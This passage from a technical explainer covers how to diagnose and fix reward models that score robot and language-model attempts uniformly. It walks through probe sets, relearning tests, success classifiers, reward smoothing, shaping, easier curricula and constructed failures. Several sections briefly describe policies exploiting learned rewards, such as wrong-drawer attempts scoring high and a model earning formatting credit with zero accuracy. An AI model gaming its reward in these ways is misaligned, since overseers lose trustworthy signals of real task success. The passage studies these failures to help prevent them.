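| Average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures | 50% | 87% | 50% |
| Success-failure gap | 0 | 0.63 | 0.002 |
| Chance that a success outscores a failure (ties count as half) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with true quality | undefined | 1 | 1 |

The success-failure gap is the average score of the successes minus that of the failures. Rank correlation measures how well the order of the scores matches the order of true quality, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. Both measures are necessary because a model can have a perfect order but a very small gap, as the compressed model does, and shifts of a few thousandths in its scores could change that order.

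One success is too few to test whether a reward model discriminates. With one success and 19 failures, random scores would rank the success highest one time in 20. With 20 successes and 20 failures, a reward model that scores at random will usually give the success the higher score in between 32% and 68% of success-failure pairs. With 100 of each, the range narrows to between 42% and 58%.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, used a probe set of this kind to test robot world models, which predict the results of a robot's actions. One of these models also outputs a value for how well the actions will turn out, so it can serve as a judge. The team altered the actions partway through successful demonstrations and ran the altered versions in a simulator to see which still succeeded. This gave 484 failures and 1,196 successes on one group of tasks. The average value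 was 0.601 for the failures and 0.603 for their successful counterparts, and a success outscored a failure about 50% of the time.

The same model's results show why a probe set needs both successes and failures. On another group of tasks, it gave a value of 0.5 or less to 97.5% of failures, but also to 99.7% of successes. A probe set containing only failures would have made it look accurate. Further training can lower the values for failures without improving discrimination much. In one of the team's experiments, training on new examples of failure reduced the share of failures with values above 0.5 from 79% to 67%. The gap between successes and failures rose only from 0.003 to 0.014, because the values for successes fell as well.

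A good overall result can still hide a type of failure that the reward model scores too high. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, Robometer's overall figure of 85% is a weighted average over the types of failure:

0.85 ≈ 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91

Wrong-drawer attempts made up about 17% of the failures, so they lowered the figure only from 91% to 85%. A probe set should therefore record the type of each failure, so that rare but important types can be scored separately.

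Luo and colleagues turned this into a test to run before training. They score the initial policy's attempts and compare the average score of each type of failure with that of the attempts it could replace. Wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.61, against 0.32 for all attempts, so the test predicted that training would make them more common, and it did. The test's predictions were right in all nine of their training studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. The test took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

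### Deliberately good and bad episodes

If the robot arm has never succeeded, someone can create successes for the probe set by guiding it through the task by hand and then stepping out of view. The reward model then scores the recording. A score of 0.02 when the cup is standing on the plate is direct evidence that the model gives low scores regardless of the outcome. A score of 0.9 means that the low scores for the arm's own attempts are probably correct. If the arm always succeeds, someone can stage failures instead.

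Staged episodes can differ from real ones in ways unrelated to success. A hand-guided arm may move more smoothly than one controlled by the policy, and the reward model may respond to that difference. Staging a success and a failure by the same method, with the same person and lighting, removes most of the problem. The recordings also have to stay out of the training data to remain a valid test.

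RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark that Liang and colleagues published with their survey in November 2026, shows which bad episodes are worth including. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks under learned policies. Its failures arose naturally, but some types are rare, so the team grouped the relevant videos into four contrast suites. Each suite separates real achievement from something that usually accompanies it. For the arm with the cup, they would correspond to:

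- going through the motions of moving the cup with an empty gripper (action without effect)
- putting the cup on the wrong plate (a broken instruction)
- putting the cup on the plate and then knocking it off (an achievement later lost)
- putting the cup on the plate where the camera can't see it (missing evidence)

The team tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general vision-language models and one model that chooses between fixed answers. On the 34 failures from the first two suites, it counted how often a failed attempt scored at least as high as a typical completed one. The rate was 3% for the reward model Flora-Rewarder and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B. One failure out of 34 is 3%, so small differences between these rates mean little, but the difference between 3% and 72% is too large to be chance.

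The models also differed in how often their scores fell when something already achieved was lost. The benchmark labels the state of the task second by second, and 66 of the drops in its labels came from such losses. Robometer's score fell at 55% of these drops, VLAC-Cut's at 15% and RoboReward's at none. All 66 drops came from seven attempts, so this is weaker evidence than the number of drops suggests.

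When the camera view hid the decisive moment, 24 of the 26 evaluators tested on this became less accurate. When the view showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general models still reported progress in 55% to 99% of the steps when asked to compare two moments. Their instructions made them choose between progress and regress, so the test can't show whether they would have declined to answer if allowed.

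The benchmark also shows a weakness in a common test of progress models, which measures how closely their scores follow the order of the frames in successful videos. The task advances as time passes in these videos, so a clock would pass the test. Liang and colleagues included a clock as a control, and it had a perfect correlation of 1.000, higher than any of the evaluators, without using the images. RoboReward had a correlation of 0.81, among the highest of the specialised models, but was the worst of them at detecting when a task went backwards. When the true state of the task changed from one second to the next, the change was an improvement 90% of the time. A program that always answered "improving" beat nine of the 18 specialised models tested with a single camera, even on a measure that gives improvements and setbacks equal weight.

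RoboReward's results also show that a model can give nearly the same score throughout an episode and still distinguish between episodes. Its output stayed the same in 73% of the steps, partly because it has only five grades. Yet when whole attempts were ranked by its final score, 93% of the top tenth were complete successes, compared with 47% for a random choice. That is good enough for picking out successful recordings or giving one reward at the end of an episode, but not for rewarding each step. The checks should therefore score episodes the same way training will.

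### The relearning test

A reward model's results on recorded episodes only loosely predict how well a policy will learn from it. The relearning test measures this directly by freezing the reward model, training a new policy on it from scratch and measuring that policy's true performance. The new policy starts out clumsy, so the test also checks how the reward model scores behaviour that the original policy may have stopped producing long ago.

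McKinney and colleagues carried out an early controlled study of this kind. Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged runner is rewarded for speed and penalised slightly for effort. They trained a reward model together with a policy, which they called the sampler because it supplied the clips for comparison. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, and a program used the true reward to choose the better clip in each. The sampler's training varied across runs from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each amount of training, the team made ten runs and trained five new policies on each run's reward model, 50 in all.

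Samplers with larger budgets performed better, but new policies trained on the resulting reward models performed worse. In the example datasets, the clips covered the full range of quality at 1 million steps but were concentrated at the high end at 8 million. McKinney and colleagues think the reward model fitted the high end too closely and gave poor guidance to policies that were just starting to learn. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they varied the sampler's budget and not the mix of clips itself. The number of comparisons was the same throughout, so a shortage of labels can't explain the trend.

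The effect didn't appear in every task. In a 10-by-10 grid where the agent earned reward for reaching one corner, training the sampler for longer did not noticeably harm the new policies, which did slightly better than the samplers and levelled off. The learned reward did drift away from the true one after about 400,000 steps, according to a measure that ignores scale and other differences that don't affect the best policy. The team suggests that the task is too simple to leave much room for partial failure, because the sampler either finds the best policy or explores too little to learn anything useful.

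With a single network as the reward model in the two-room world, a 20-by-20 grid, some new policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The team calculated the new policies directly from the learned reward instead of training them by trial and error, so a poor training algorithm can't explain the failures. The failed policies went to the outer room because the reward model gave it spuriously high scores, which is a different error from scoring all behaviour alike.

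An ensemble removed these failures. The team trained five networks on different random resamples of the comparisons, put their outputs on a common scale and used the average as the reward. All the new policies then did at least as well as their samplers, while the samplers' own performance barely changed. Averaging works because the networks tend to make different errors where there is no data. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of their average is 1/√5, or about 45%, of a single network's. Averaging doesn't help when all the networks make the same error. If all five give an unseen success 0.01, the average is also 0.01.

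McKinney and colleagues caution that their tasks and reward functions were simple, and that what helped there may not help at larger scale. The test also needs a measure of true performance, which on a real robot may mean people judging many episodes. It needs several new policies, since results can vary widely between them, and it can be too strict for a team that will only keep improving its current policy. A good average can also hide harmful behaviour, as when success and wrong-drawer attempts rose together in the drawer experiment.

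### Other faults that look like a uniform verdict

A policy may fail to improve even when its reward model is sound, so it helps to compare perceived success, which is how well the policy does according to the reward model, with true success. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of robots that learn only from a video-language model's scores, uses this comparison to sort failures. High perceived success with low true success suggests that the policy is exploiting the reward model. If both are low, the rewards may be too flat or noisy to learn from. A reward model trained on mostly successes can also produce high perceived success by scoring everything 0.99, but then the score is high from the start, whereas exploitation makes it climb during training.

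A team can test the policy optimiser, the algorithm that updates the policy, by training the same policy on a reward known to be correct. Luo and colleagues did this in every comparison, using the simulator's record of task completion as the reward and keeping the starting policy and training budget the same. If the policy doesn't improve with the correct reward either, changing the reward model won't be enough.

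The control has to start from a policy that sometimes succeeds. Otherwise, a correct reward that is rarely earned will look like a weak optimiser. In Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding experiments, every method that failed when the model never found a solution worked on a version of the task that the model initially solved about 20% of the time. A software fault can also keep the reward at zero. When the reward is stuck there, Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on training language models, recommends first checking the variance within groups, the code that extracts the final answer and the reward for correct formatting. Feeding the checker a known correct answer tests the extraction code in seconds.

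If two raters often disagree about the same clips, noisy labels are a likely cause of the reward model's poor discrimination. The training loss also helps identify the cause, since noisy success labels keep it high and one-sided labels don't. It is less useful with preference comparisons, because random answers and ties give the same loss.

The table assumes success-or-failure labels. Its last two rows describe training with the reward model frozen, starting from a policy that sometimes succeeds.

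| Check | Uniform verdict | Weak policy optimiser | Noisy labels | Correct reward that is rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent labels | Nearly all the same | Usually mixed | Mixed | Nearly all failures |
| Spread of scores over the policy's attempts | Close to zero | Clear | Changes when the model is refitted | Close to zero until a success |
| Staged success against staged failure | Nearly equal scores | Clear gap | Small or unstable gap | Clear gap |
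| Second rater on the same clips | Agrees | Agrees | Often disagrees | Agrees |
| Training on the current reward | Little or no improvement | Little or no improvement | Slow or erratic improvement | Improvement |
| Training on a known correct reward | Improvement | Little or no improvement | Improvement | Improvement |

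## When the agent nearly always fails: supplying successes and partial credit

If a robot arm never gets the cup onto the plate, neither the reward model nor the policy has any successes to learn from. Some remedies help only one of the two, and a team that fixes only one may see no improvement.

| Remedy | What the team needs | What it mainly helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of finished states | Pictures or sensor readings of the finished task | Reward model | The agent's states look so unlike the examples that they all score near zero |
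| Demonstrations | Whole successful attempts by a person or another policy | Both | The reward model overlooks the few successes, or the demonstrations cover too little of the task |
| Easier tasks or starting points | Versions that the agent sometimes completes | Policy | A shortcut solves the easy version but not the hard one |
| Graded labels | A way to rank failures | Both | The agent collects the partial credit and goes no further |
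| A reward model that stays uncertain | Examples of success and extra computing time | Both | Unfamiliar states are too numerous, dangerous or irrelevant to the task |

### Success examples against the agent's own states

Finished states are usually the cheapest successes to collect. Someone puts the cup on the plate by hand, takes a picture, moves things around and repeats. Nobody has to show how the arm could get there. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, built a training method called VICE on such examples:

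1. A person supplies examples of finished states.
2. The policy makes some attempts, and the system records the states it visits.
3. A classifier learns to tell the examples (label 1) from the policy's states (label 0).
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on a reward computed from the classifier's output. Then the process returns to step 2.

Nobody has to label failures, because every state the policy visits counts as a negative example. If the arm finds a pose that wrongly scores high, refreshing the negatives soon adds that pose to them, and its score falls.

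Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained only once, on the same success examples and the states visited by a random policy. In one simulated task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. On average, it ended 2.71 metres from the goal with the fixed classifier and 0.64 metres away with VICE. With the simulator's own reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, it ended 1.61 metres away, but those results varied widely over five trials, so VICE's advantage over that reward is uncertain here. The advantage was clearer in a task where an arm pushed a cylinder, but the simulator's reward did best in a small maze. Fu and colleagues concluded that the learned reward guides the policy by increasing nearer the goal.

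An accurate classifier would not give this guidance. Suppose that a state makes up a share g of the success examples and a share v of the policy's states, and that training uses equal numbers of each. The output that minimises the cross-entropy loss is

best output = g / (g + v)

A cup held just above the plate never appears among the examples, so g is 0 and the best output is 0, the same as for a cup lying untouched on the table. The helpful slope in VICE therefore depends on classifier errors that happen to favour states near the goal. Li and colleagues observe in *MURAL* that methods of this kind had mostly worked on tasks that needed little exploration.

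When the arm starts to succeed, its successes go into the negatives along with everything else. If its states come to match the examples exactly, g equals v in the formula and the best output is 0.5. A team that counts only scores above 0.85 as successes would then reject all of the arm's real successes. If someone can check the arm's attempts, it is better to move those successes to the positive examples.

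A classifier that gives nearly the same prediction for every state early in training may still improve. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) trains a classifier to predict whether success will come later, using success examples and the classifier's own predictions for the next state. In a simple navigation task, its predictions were nearly uniform at first but later became much higher near the examples. The spread check is therefore worth repeating after some training, before concluding that a classifier is stuck.

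### A classifier that stays uncertain

MURAL keeps the success examples and the policy's own states, but changes how the classifier scores a state. The underlying method, conditional normalised maximum likelihood, fits the classifier twice for each state:

1. Add the state to the training data with the label "success", fit the classifier, and record the probability of success it gives that state, p₁.
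2. Add the state with the label "failure" instead, fit the classifier again, and record the probability of failure it gives that state, p₀.
3. Set the reward to p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

Suppose the arm has left the cup in the same spot on the table hundreds of times. One added success label can't outweigh those failures, so p₁ might be 0.02 and p₀ 0.99, which gives a reward of 0.02. If the arm has never held the cup above the plate, the classifier can easily fit either label for that position, so p₁ and p₀ might both be 0.95, which gives a reward of 0.5.

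The result is exact if the classifier has a separate parameter for each state and so can't generalise between them. Let N be the number of times the policy has visited a state, and G the number of times the state appears among the success examples. Adding one success makes the fitted probability of success (G + 1)/(N + G + 1). Adding one failure makes the fitted probability of failure (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

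reward = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2)

The formula is the same as Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability from a few trials. For a state with no success examples, it gives 1/(N + 2), where N is the number of visits, so it works like a novelty bonus, an extra reward for rarely visited states. A state with 98 visits gets 0.01, and a state the policy has never visited gets 0.5. An ordinary classifier would give the first state 0 and have no data on the second.

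A neural network's ability to generalise can also help guide the agent towards the goal. In a simulated task where an arm had to lift a ball to a target, MURAL's reward increased towards the target, even at heights to which the arm had never lifted the ball. An ordinary classifier had a sharp boundary and gave little guidance.

Fitting a network twice for every state took 15 to 21 seconds per state, or an estimated four to six hours per round of 1,000 steps. To avoid this, MURAL uses meta-learning, which trains the network's starting weights so that a single small update approximates a full refit. This reduced the time to about 0.009 seconds per state. A round took 39 to 74 seconds, compared with 20 to 48 for an ordinary classifier.

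Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks, with 150 success examples and five random seeds per task: two mazes, three robot-arm jobs (pushing a puck, lifting a ball and opening a door), a four-legged robot in a maze, and a robot hand moving an object. They compared it with methods that included VICE, VICE with a novelty bonus, exploration methods that ignore the success examples, a learned measure of distance, and ordinary reinforcement learning with a sparse reward. MURAL learned faster than VICE and usually ended with a higher success rate than the other methods. It also did at least as well as a reward based on straight-line distance to the goal. Some of the other methods got closer to the goal without reaching it, because they were stuck behind an obstacle.

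Without meta-training, a single update approximated the refit badly and performance fell sharply. The team also tried training the uncertain classifier without success examples and adding its output to an ordinary classifier's reward as a novelty bonus. This did poorly too, so a novelty bonus alone doesn't explain MURAL's results. The team then shuffled the coordinates of one maze so that the classifier no longer received similar inputs for neighbouring places. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, while VICE did much worse. MURAL worked better with the original coordinates, however, so it seems to benefit from both the novelty effect and generalisation from the success examples.

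These results may not carry over to a robot with a camera. The classifiers received positions and joint angles, or only the object's position in the robot-hand task. In camera images, a new shadow might make a state look unfamiliar and give it a reward near 0.5. A real arm also can't safely try every unfamiliar movement.

### Rare successes that the reward model leaves out

Even after the agent collects a few successes, the reward model may not learn from them. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) reports this problem in DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a simulation of its environment and trains the policy inside it. The environment's reward is correct, but the policy learns only from a reward model's predictions of it. If the reward model fails to predict a rare reward, the policy can't learn from that reward, even when the agent has earned it in the real environment.

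The team attributes part of the problem to timing. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives at step 50. Predicting it one step late gives a squared error of 1 at each of two steps, for a total of 2, while predicting zero throughout gives a total of 1. If the reward is equally likely to arrive at any of five steps, predicting 0.2 at each gives a total error of 0.8. This is only slightly better than predicting zero, so training favours it only weakly.

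The omissions affected behaviour. In RoboDesk, a simulated desk where a robot had to complete three jobs in order, the reward model didn't reliably detect when the second job was complete, and the policy learned the first job and got stuck there. In an earthmoving simulation, the reward model missed successful dumps, and the policy often dropped rocks beside the truck.

DreamSmooth spreads each reward over neighbouring steps before training the reward model. A reward of 300 at one step, for example, can become about 33 at each of nine steps. The total stays the same, but a slightly early or late prediction now incurs a much smaller penalty. Smoothing improved performance in RoboDesk, the earthmoving task and a block-turning task with a robot hand, with three seeds for each.

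In Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, smoothing improved reward prediction for 15 of the 19 achievements the agents reached, but two of the three types of smoothing made the agent play worse. Both spread rewards backwards as well as forwards in time, so the reward model had to predict success before it happened. Lee and colleagues suspected that this produced false positives, and tested one-sided versions. Spreading rewards only to later steps worked best, and spreading them only to earlier steps worked worst. A robot arm could have the same problem, because an arm about to set the cup on the plate may look like one about to miss. Smoothing should therefore spread rewards only to the steps after a success, unless the reward model can tell a coming success from a coming miss.

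The rarity of rewards was only part of the cause. Drawing half of the training sequences from those that contained a rare reward improved RoboDesk performance, but learning was slower than with smoothing. This approach, called oversampling, also requires someone to decide which rewards count as rare and important. Making the reward model larger had almost no effect.

Smoothing also needs some successes to spread. An agent trained from scratch with another algorithm, MBPO, earned no meaningful rewards in RoboDesk or the robot-hand task. The team then added 68 and 100 recorded episodes from skilled policies. The agent still failed at both tasks with these demonstrations alone. When the team also smoothed the reward model's targets, it learned the first part of the robot-hand task.

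### Demonstrations and a reward for getting closer

DreamSmooth's main tasks mostly had frequent small rewards as well as rare large ones. In *SLOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried smoothing on robot tasks that rewarded only completion, and found no significant improvement even with demonstrations. They think this is because smoothing spreads the reward for a success over a few steps but gives no guidance through the rest of the episode. They used their own version of the method, so a better-tuned one might have worked better.

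SLOPE instead trains the reward model to predict whether each step brings the agent closer to success. It uses the agent's value function, a learned estimate of the total future reward from each state. If Φ is the estimated value of a state and γ is the discount factor, the new target is

shaped reward = reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose γ = 0.95, a cup on the table has a value of 0.2, and a cup held above the plate has a value of 0.8. Moving the cup above the plate earns 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.56, and putting it back on the table earns 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.61, so the arm can't collect reward by moving the cup back and forth. If Φ stays fixed, this kind of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged. SLOPE updates Φ during training, so the guarantee applies separately to each version of Φ.

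The second part of SLOPE is mild optimism. When training the value function, SLOPE gives underestimates a weight of 0.55 and overestimates a weight of 0.45. If 1% of attempts from a state succeed, this raises the best estimate at a single step only from 0.010 to about 0.012, but the effect can build up because each estimate depends on later ones. On two difficult tasks, shaping alone led to higher final success than optimism alone. Adding optimism to shaping raised final success on one task and mainly sped up learning on the other. Stronger optimism made results worse.

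The team's comparison on ManiSkill3, a set of simulated robot tasks, also shows how much different kinds of help contributed:

| Method | Help besides the completion reward | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | None | 0% |
| MoDem | Demonstrations | 55% |
| DEMO³ | Demonstrations and hand-made rewards for each stage | 74% |
| SLOPE | Demonstrations, shaping and optimism | 92% |

DEMO³ also reached about 55% without the stage rewards, so they added nearly 20 percentage points. SLOPE did better without anyone dividing the tasks into stages. But its 5 to 100 demonstrations per task all came from an agent trained on detailed rewards and full information about the simulated world, which a team that needed SLOPE would probably not have.

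The real-robot tests are closer to the cup-and-plate problem. A person supplied one demonstration each for pressing a button and pushing a cube, and ten for grasping a cube. The operator also judged success and corrected the arm during training. After about an hour, SLOPE succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on both pushing and grasping, while MoDem succeeded in 3 at pushing and 7 at grasping.

SLOPE can't fix a reward model that scores every outcome the same. It estimates values from rewards for completed tasks, and in these experiments a program or a person supplied those rewards correctly. If a success classifier labels every attempt a failure, the values stay nearly equal, and so do the shaped rewards. The team needs correct labels for some successes before shaping can spread their effect to earlier steps.

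### Partial credit for failures

Even when there are no successes, preference comparisons and progress labels can rank some failures above others. It is difficult to choose partial credit that leads the agent towards completing the full task.

Time is an easy but unreliable basis for such labels. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, start with successful demonstrations and add the agent's failures as training proceeds. Each state in a successful episode gets a positive label, and each state in a failed episode gets a negative one. Labels grow in size as the episode goes on, because a late state is more likely to be close to the final outcome. For step t of an episode with T steps, the size is

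w(t) = 1 − [1 − (exp(αt) − 1)/(exp(αT) − 1)]^t

where α controls how quickly it grows. With T = 100 and α = 0.05, the size is 0.04 at step 10, 0.51 at step 30 and 0.98 at step 50. This avoids strong blame for the early steps of a failed attempt.

One-sided data can still affect the method. Suppose an arm grips the cup at step 30 in 10 successful demonstrations and in 990 attempts that fail later. The reward that minimises squared error for that grip is the average label, −0.98 × w(30). The grip is necessary, but its reward is almost as low as that of a step that occurs only in failures. Giving the two groups equal total weight would bring the average to zero, which at least removes the penalty.

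Language models can stop improving when partial credit is too easy to earn. Verma describes a common setup in which a model gets a small reward for formatting its answer correctly and a larger one for a correct answer. The model learns the format, and the total reward rises while accuracy stays at zero. Once every answer has the right format, all the scores are equal again and learning stops. Tracking each part of the reward separately makes this easy to notice.

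A learned judge can give more informative credit. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested one on mathematics problems, including 823 out of 5,584 that the initial model failed in all eight attempts. The judge estimates the probability r that the final answer is correct, and a critic scores the progress made in the solution:

score = r + (1 − r) × 0.5 × progress

If two wrong answers both have r = 0.05 but progress scores of 0.6 and 0.2, their total scores are about 0.34 and 0.15. Because the totals differ, the policy can learn from a group of wrong answers that would all get the same score if checked only against an answer key.

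On the full set of training problems, this reward worked as well as the answer key. On 1,758 hard problems, where the initial model had succeeded in at most three of eight attempts, its graded scores gave the policy something to learn from but worked less well than the answer key. However, the initial model had solved 935 of those problems at least once, so the answer key was still informative for more than half of them. The result doesn't show which reward is better when every answer is wrong.

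### Easier tasks and easier starting points

If the agent never succeeds at the full task, it may succeed at a simpler one. Prakash and Buvanesh tested this idea with the path-finding problem that their language model couldn't solve. The model has to give the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its ten branches, which have ten nodes each. A program compares the answer with the correct path.

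The standard method, a version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, never succeeded. Neither did the three methods designed for scarce rewards (VinePPO, Progress Rewards and Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning). With Progress Rewards, stronger models gave non-zero credit for 50% to 60% of steps, but the trained model often began repeating characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh think the stronger models behaved too differently from the model in training. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning trains the model to get at least one correct answer in several attempts. When failure is almost certain, it penalises wrong answers very heavily, which also led to repeated characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the initial model stopped the repetition but didn't help the model solve the problem.

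Adding easier problems worked without any change to Dr. GRPO. When half of the training problems were easier ones, with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve about 85% of the hard problems. A model trained only on the easier problems solved about 65% of the hard ones, which shows that much of what it learned carried over.

An invented example shows why this can happen. If a model gets each step right half the time, it completes a ten-step problem about once in 1,000 attempts, but a five-step problem about once in 32. The shorter problem therefore produces successes much sooner. If training on it raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will complete all ten steps of the longer problem about 35% of the time.

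Other easy problems didn't help. On problems with two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which isn't enough when there are ten. On problems with five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections. In both cases the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5, as it would if the model solved all the easy problems and none of the hard ones. A mixture of all three easy types and the hard problems worked. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore recommend including every available level of difficulty instead of guessing the right one.

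The experiments used one small model and one type of puzzle, and the team deliberately excluded training on worked solutions, which might also have helped. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) supports the view that training needs some successes. It examined training on 190 mathematics problems that a model had answered always correctly or always wrongly in 512 attempts. The updates mostly kept the model close to its starting point and did little to improve it.

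The reward in the path-finding experiments was a fixed check, not a learned model. It would have recognised the first correct answer, so the study only covers the problem of training the policy. A learned reward model might miss that first success, so a team using one needs to label successes from the easier tasks, add them to the reward model's training data, and test whether it also recognises a success on the full task.

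For the robot arm, an easier starting point may be better than an easier task. If an episode begins with the cup held above the plate, the arm only has to lower it and open the gripper. The final state is the same as in the full task, so each success gives the reward model a real example of what it must recognise. But an arm that always starts there may learn only to lower the cup and open the gripper, much as the language model learned to check only two branches. Starting some episodes with the cup held above the plate, some with it held elsewhere, and some with it on the table would give the arm early successes while keeping the whole task in training.

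## When the data are nearly all successes: supplying failures

If every training video shows the cup landing on the plate, the reward model has no example of a miss. Public robot datasets contain few failures, even though failures should be easy to produce, for example by making a robot drop the cup.

### Why robot datasets hold few failures

Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, consists of demonstrations. When Lee and colleagues used part of it to train RoboReward, they gave every original recording the top score. Such collections exist mainly to train policies by imitation, so teams usually filter out failed attempts to keep the policy from learning to repeat them.

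Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that robotics needs more records of bad behaviour. They, too, attribute the shortage to the time and expense of collecting them. A language model can write thousands of bad answers in parallel, but a robot has to fail in real time, on hardware that may break, and someone has to reset the table afterwards. Organisations that record failures often withhold the data, as has happened with self-driving car crashes.

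### What a model learns from successes alone

In a successful demonstration of putting a cup on a plate, the cup gets closer to the plate as time passes and the arm moves along its usual path. If the progress label for frame t of T is t/T, a model can fit it using the cup's position, the elapsed time or the arm's position. When the arm goes through the same motions with an empty gripper, the cup stays where it is. A dataset of successes contains no such attempt, so training never penalises a model for relying on the time or the arm instead of the cup.

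A reward model can easily come to rely on elapsed time, because it matches the label exactly. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) uses a small progress model that receives a position marker for only the first frame of a video. With a marker on every frame, the model could infer progress from the frame number. Adding the other markers raised the rank correlation between score and time from 0.79 to 0.85 in successful videos of unseen tasks. But the model got worse at ranking failures, near-successes and successes, and the correlation with their true order fell from 0.82 to 0.71, so testing only on successful videos would have favoured the worse design.

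Motion can also cause a reward model to score a failure too highly. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues examined a failed pouring attempt that a person had scored 0.4. The unmodified Robometer raised its score to 0.77, apparently because the cup moved as it would in a successful pour. In their cup-stacking example, the score was about 0.5 before any cup had moved, and the error came from how the scene looked. Robometer made these mistakes even though it had also trained on failures, and a dataset of only successes contains nothing that could correct them.

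### An audit of three reward models

Tian and colleagues compared reward models with human judgement on recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run robot policies and score each attempt from 0 to 100. They added up a model's scores over each attempt and counted how often the totals ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the human evaluator did. Random guessing would get half the pairs right.

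They tested three models: ReWiND, which they trained on Open X-Embodiment; GVL, which prompts a general vision-language model (here GPT-5) to estimate progress; and Dopamine, a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly for picking and placing objects. Accuracy fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and to between 52% and 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard.

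The models tended to score too high when an attempt made visible progress but did something a person would reject. In one recording, the robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. In another, nuts spilled beside a plate while the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

The audit shows a gap between the models and people, but it doesn't establish that a shortage of failures causes it. Attempts at harder tasks may differ in subtler ways, which would lower accuracy whatever the training data. Adding up scores that are never negative also favours longer attempts, so length may explain some of the errors. Tian and colleagues also consider whether the models struggle because video leaves out forces and touch, but they note that people judge these attempts accurately without such signals.

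Their second experiment tests the proposed remedy more directly. GVL accepts examples in its prompt, so the team could show it failures without retraining it:

- Written descriptions of common failures at the task made little or no difference.
- Adding images from real failed attempts improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, such as picking, placing and pushing, but not on tool use.
- Adding a score for each moment of a failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10%, even on tool use and pouring.

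Nobody had scored the attempts moment by moment, so the team sampled scores from GVL. For each pair of attempts, they drew ten sets of score sequences and kept one whose totals agreed with the human's choice of the better attempt. They then used the sequence for the worse attempt as the example.

These gains may be specific to tasks with recorded failures, because the team chose the examples separately for each task. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also gave failure examples to GVL, running on GPT-4o, but its accuracy barely changed. Each of their examples had a single score for the whole attempt. The two results suggest that showing the point where an attempt went wrong helps, although the underlying models also differed.

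Some researchers would rather have reward models report their uncertainty than collect failures. Tian and colleagues object that with only successes, it is extremely hard to calibrate how often a model accepts a failure. That seems right, so even a team that relies on uncertainty estimates needs some failures to test them on.

### Changing the instruction or cutting the video short

A team can make negative examples from successful videos without touching a robot. One way is to keep the video and change the instruction. Lee and colleagues did this for RoboReward in three steps:

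1. A vision-language model describes a successful video in detail.
2. A language model writes other instructions that the video would satisfy only partly or not at all.
3. A vision-language model checks each new pairing against a scale from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met) and rejects doubtful ones.

For a video of the arm putting the cup on the plate, "put the cup in the bowl" might get a score of 2 and "open the drawer" a 1. Each new instruction has to be checked because it may describe the video correctly. If "move the cup" got a low score, the reward model would learn to reject a success.

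These examples can teach a model which task the robot should be doing, but not what poor execution looks like, because the arm still moves smoothly and completes something without slips, drops or missed grasps. They may not fully teach the task either. Robometer (Liang et al.) reports that RoboReward often gave its top score when a robot picked up the wrong object. If the video and instruction come from different rooms, a model can spot the mismatch from the background, so Robometer takes both from the same dataset in half of its mismatched pairs.

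Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short at early, middle and late points, kept the instruction the same and checked the resulting scores in the same way. A clip that ends with the cup in mid-air shows partial progress. Cutting a video short imitates an attempt that stops too soon, but not one that goes wrong and carries on, as when the arm drops the cup and finishes the movement with an empty gripper. A model might learn that a finished movement means success, and so score that attempt too high.

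To measure the effect of these examples, the team trained a model with 4 billion parameters on three mixtures of data. The errors are average distances from the correct score on the five-level scale:

| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without the shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any constructed negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

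The constructed negatives greatly reduced the error on the whole benchmark but made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures come from real policies. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, which come from a single type of robot, don't prepare a model for other robots. A less favourable reading is that the constructed negatives may have helped mainly with constructed failures. Outside RoboArena, the benchmark's failures were made by the same relabelling and cutting as those in the training data, although people checked them. Only natural failures from other robots could show which reading is right, and the benchmark has none.

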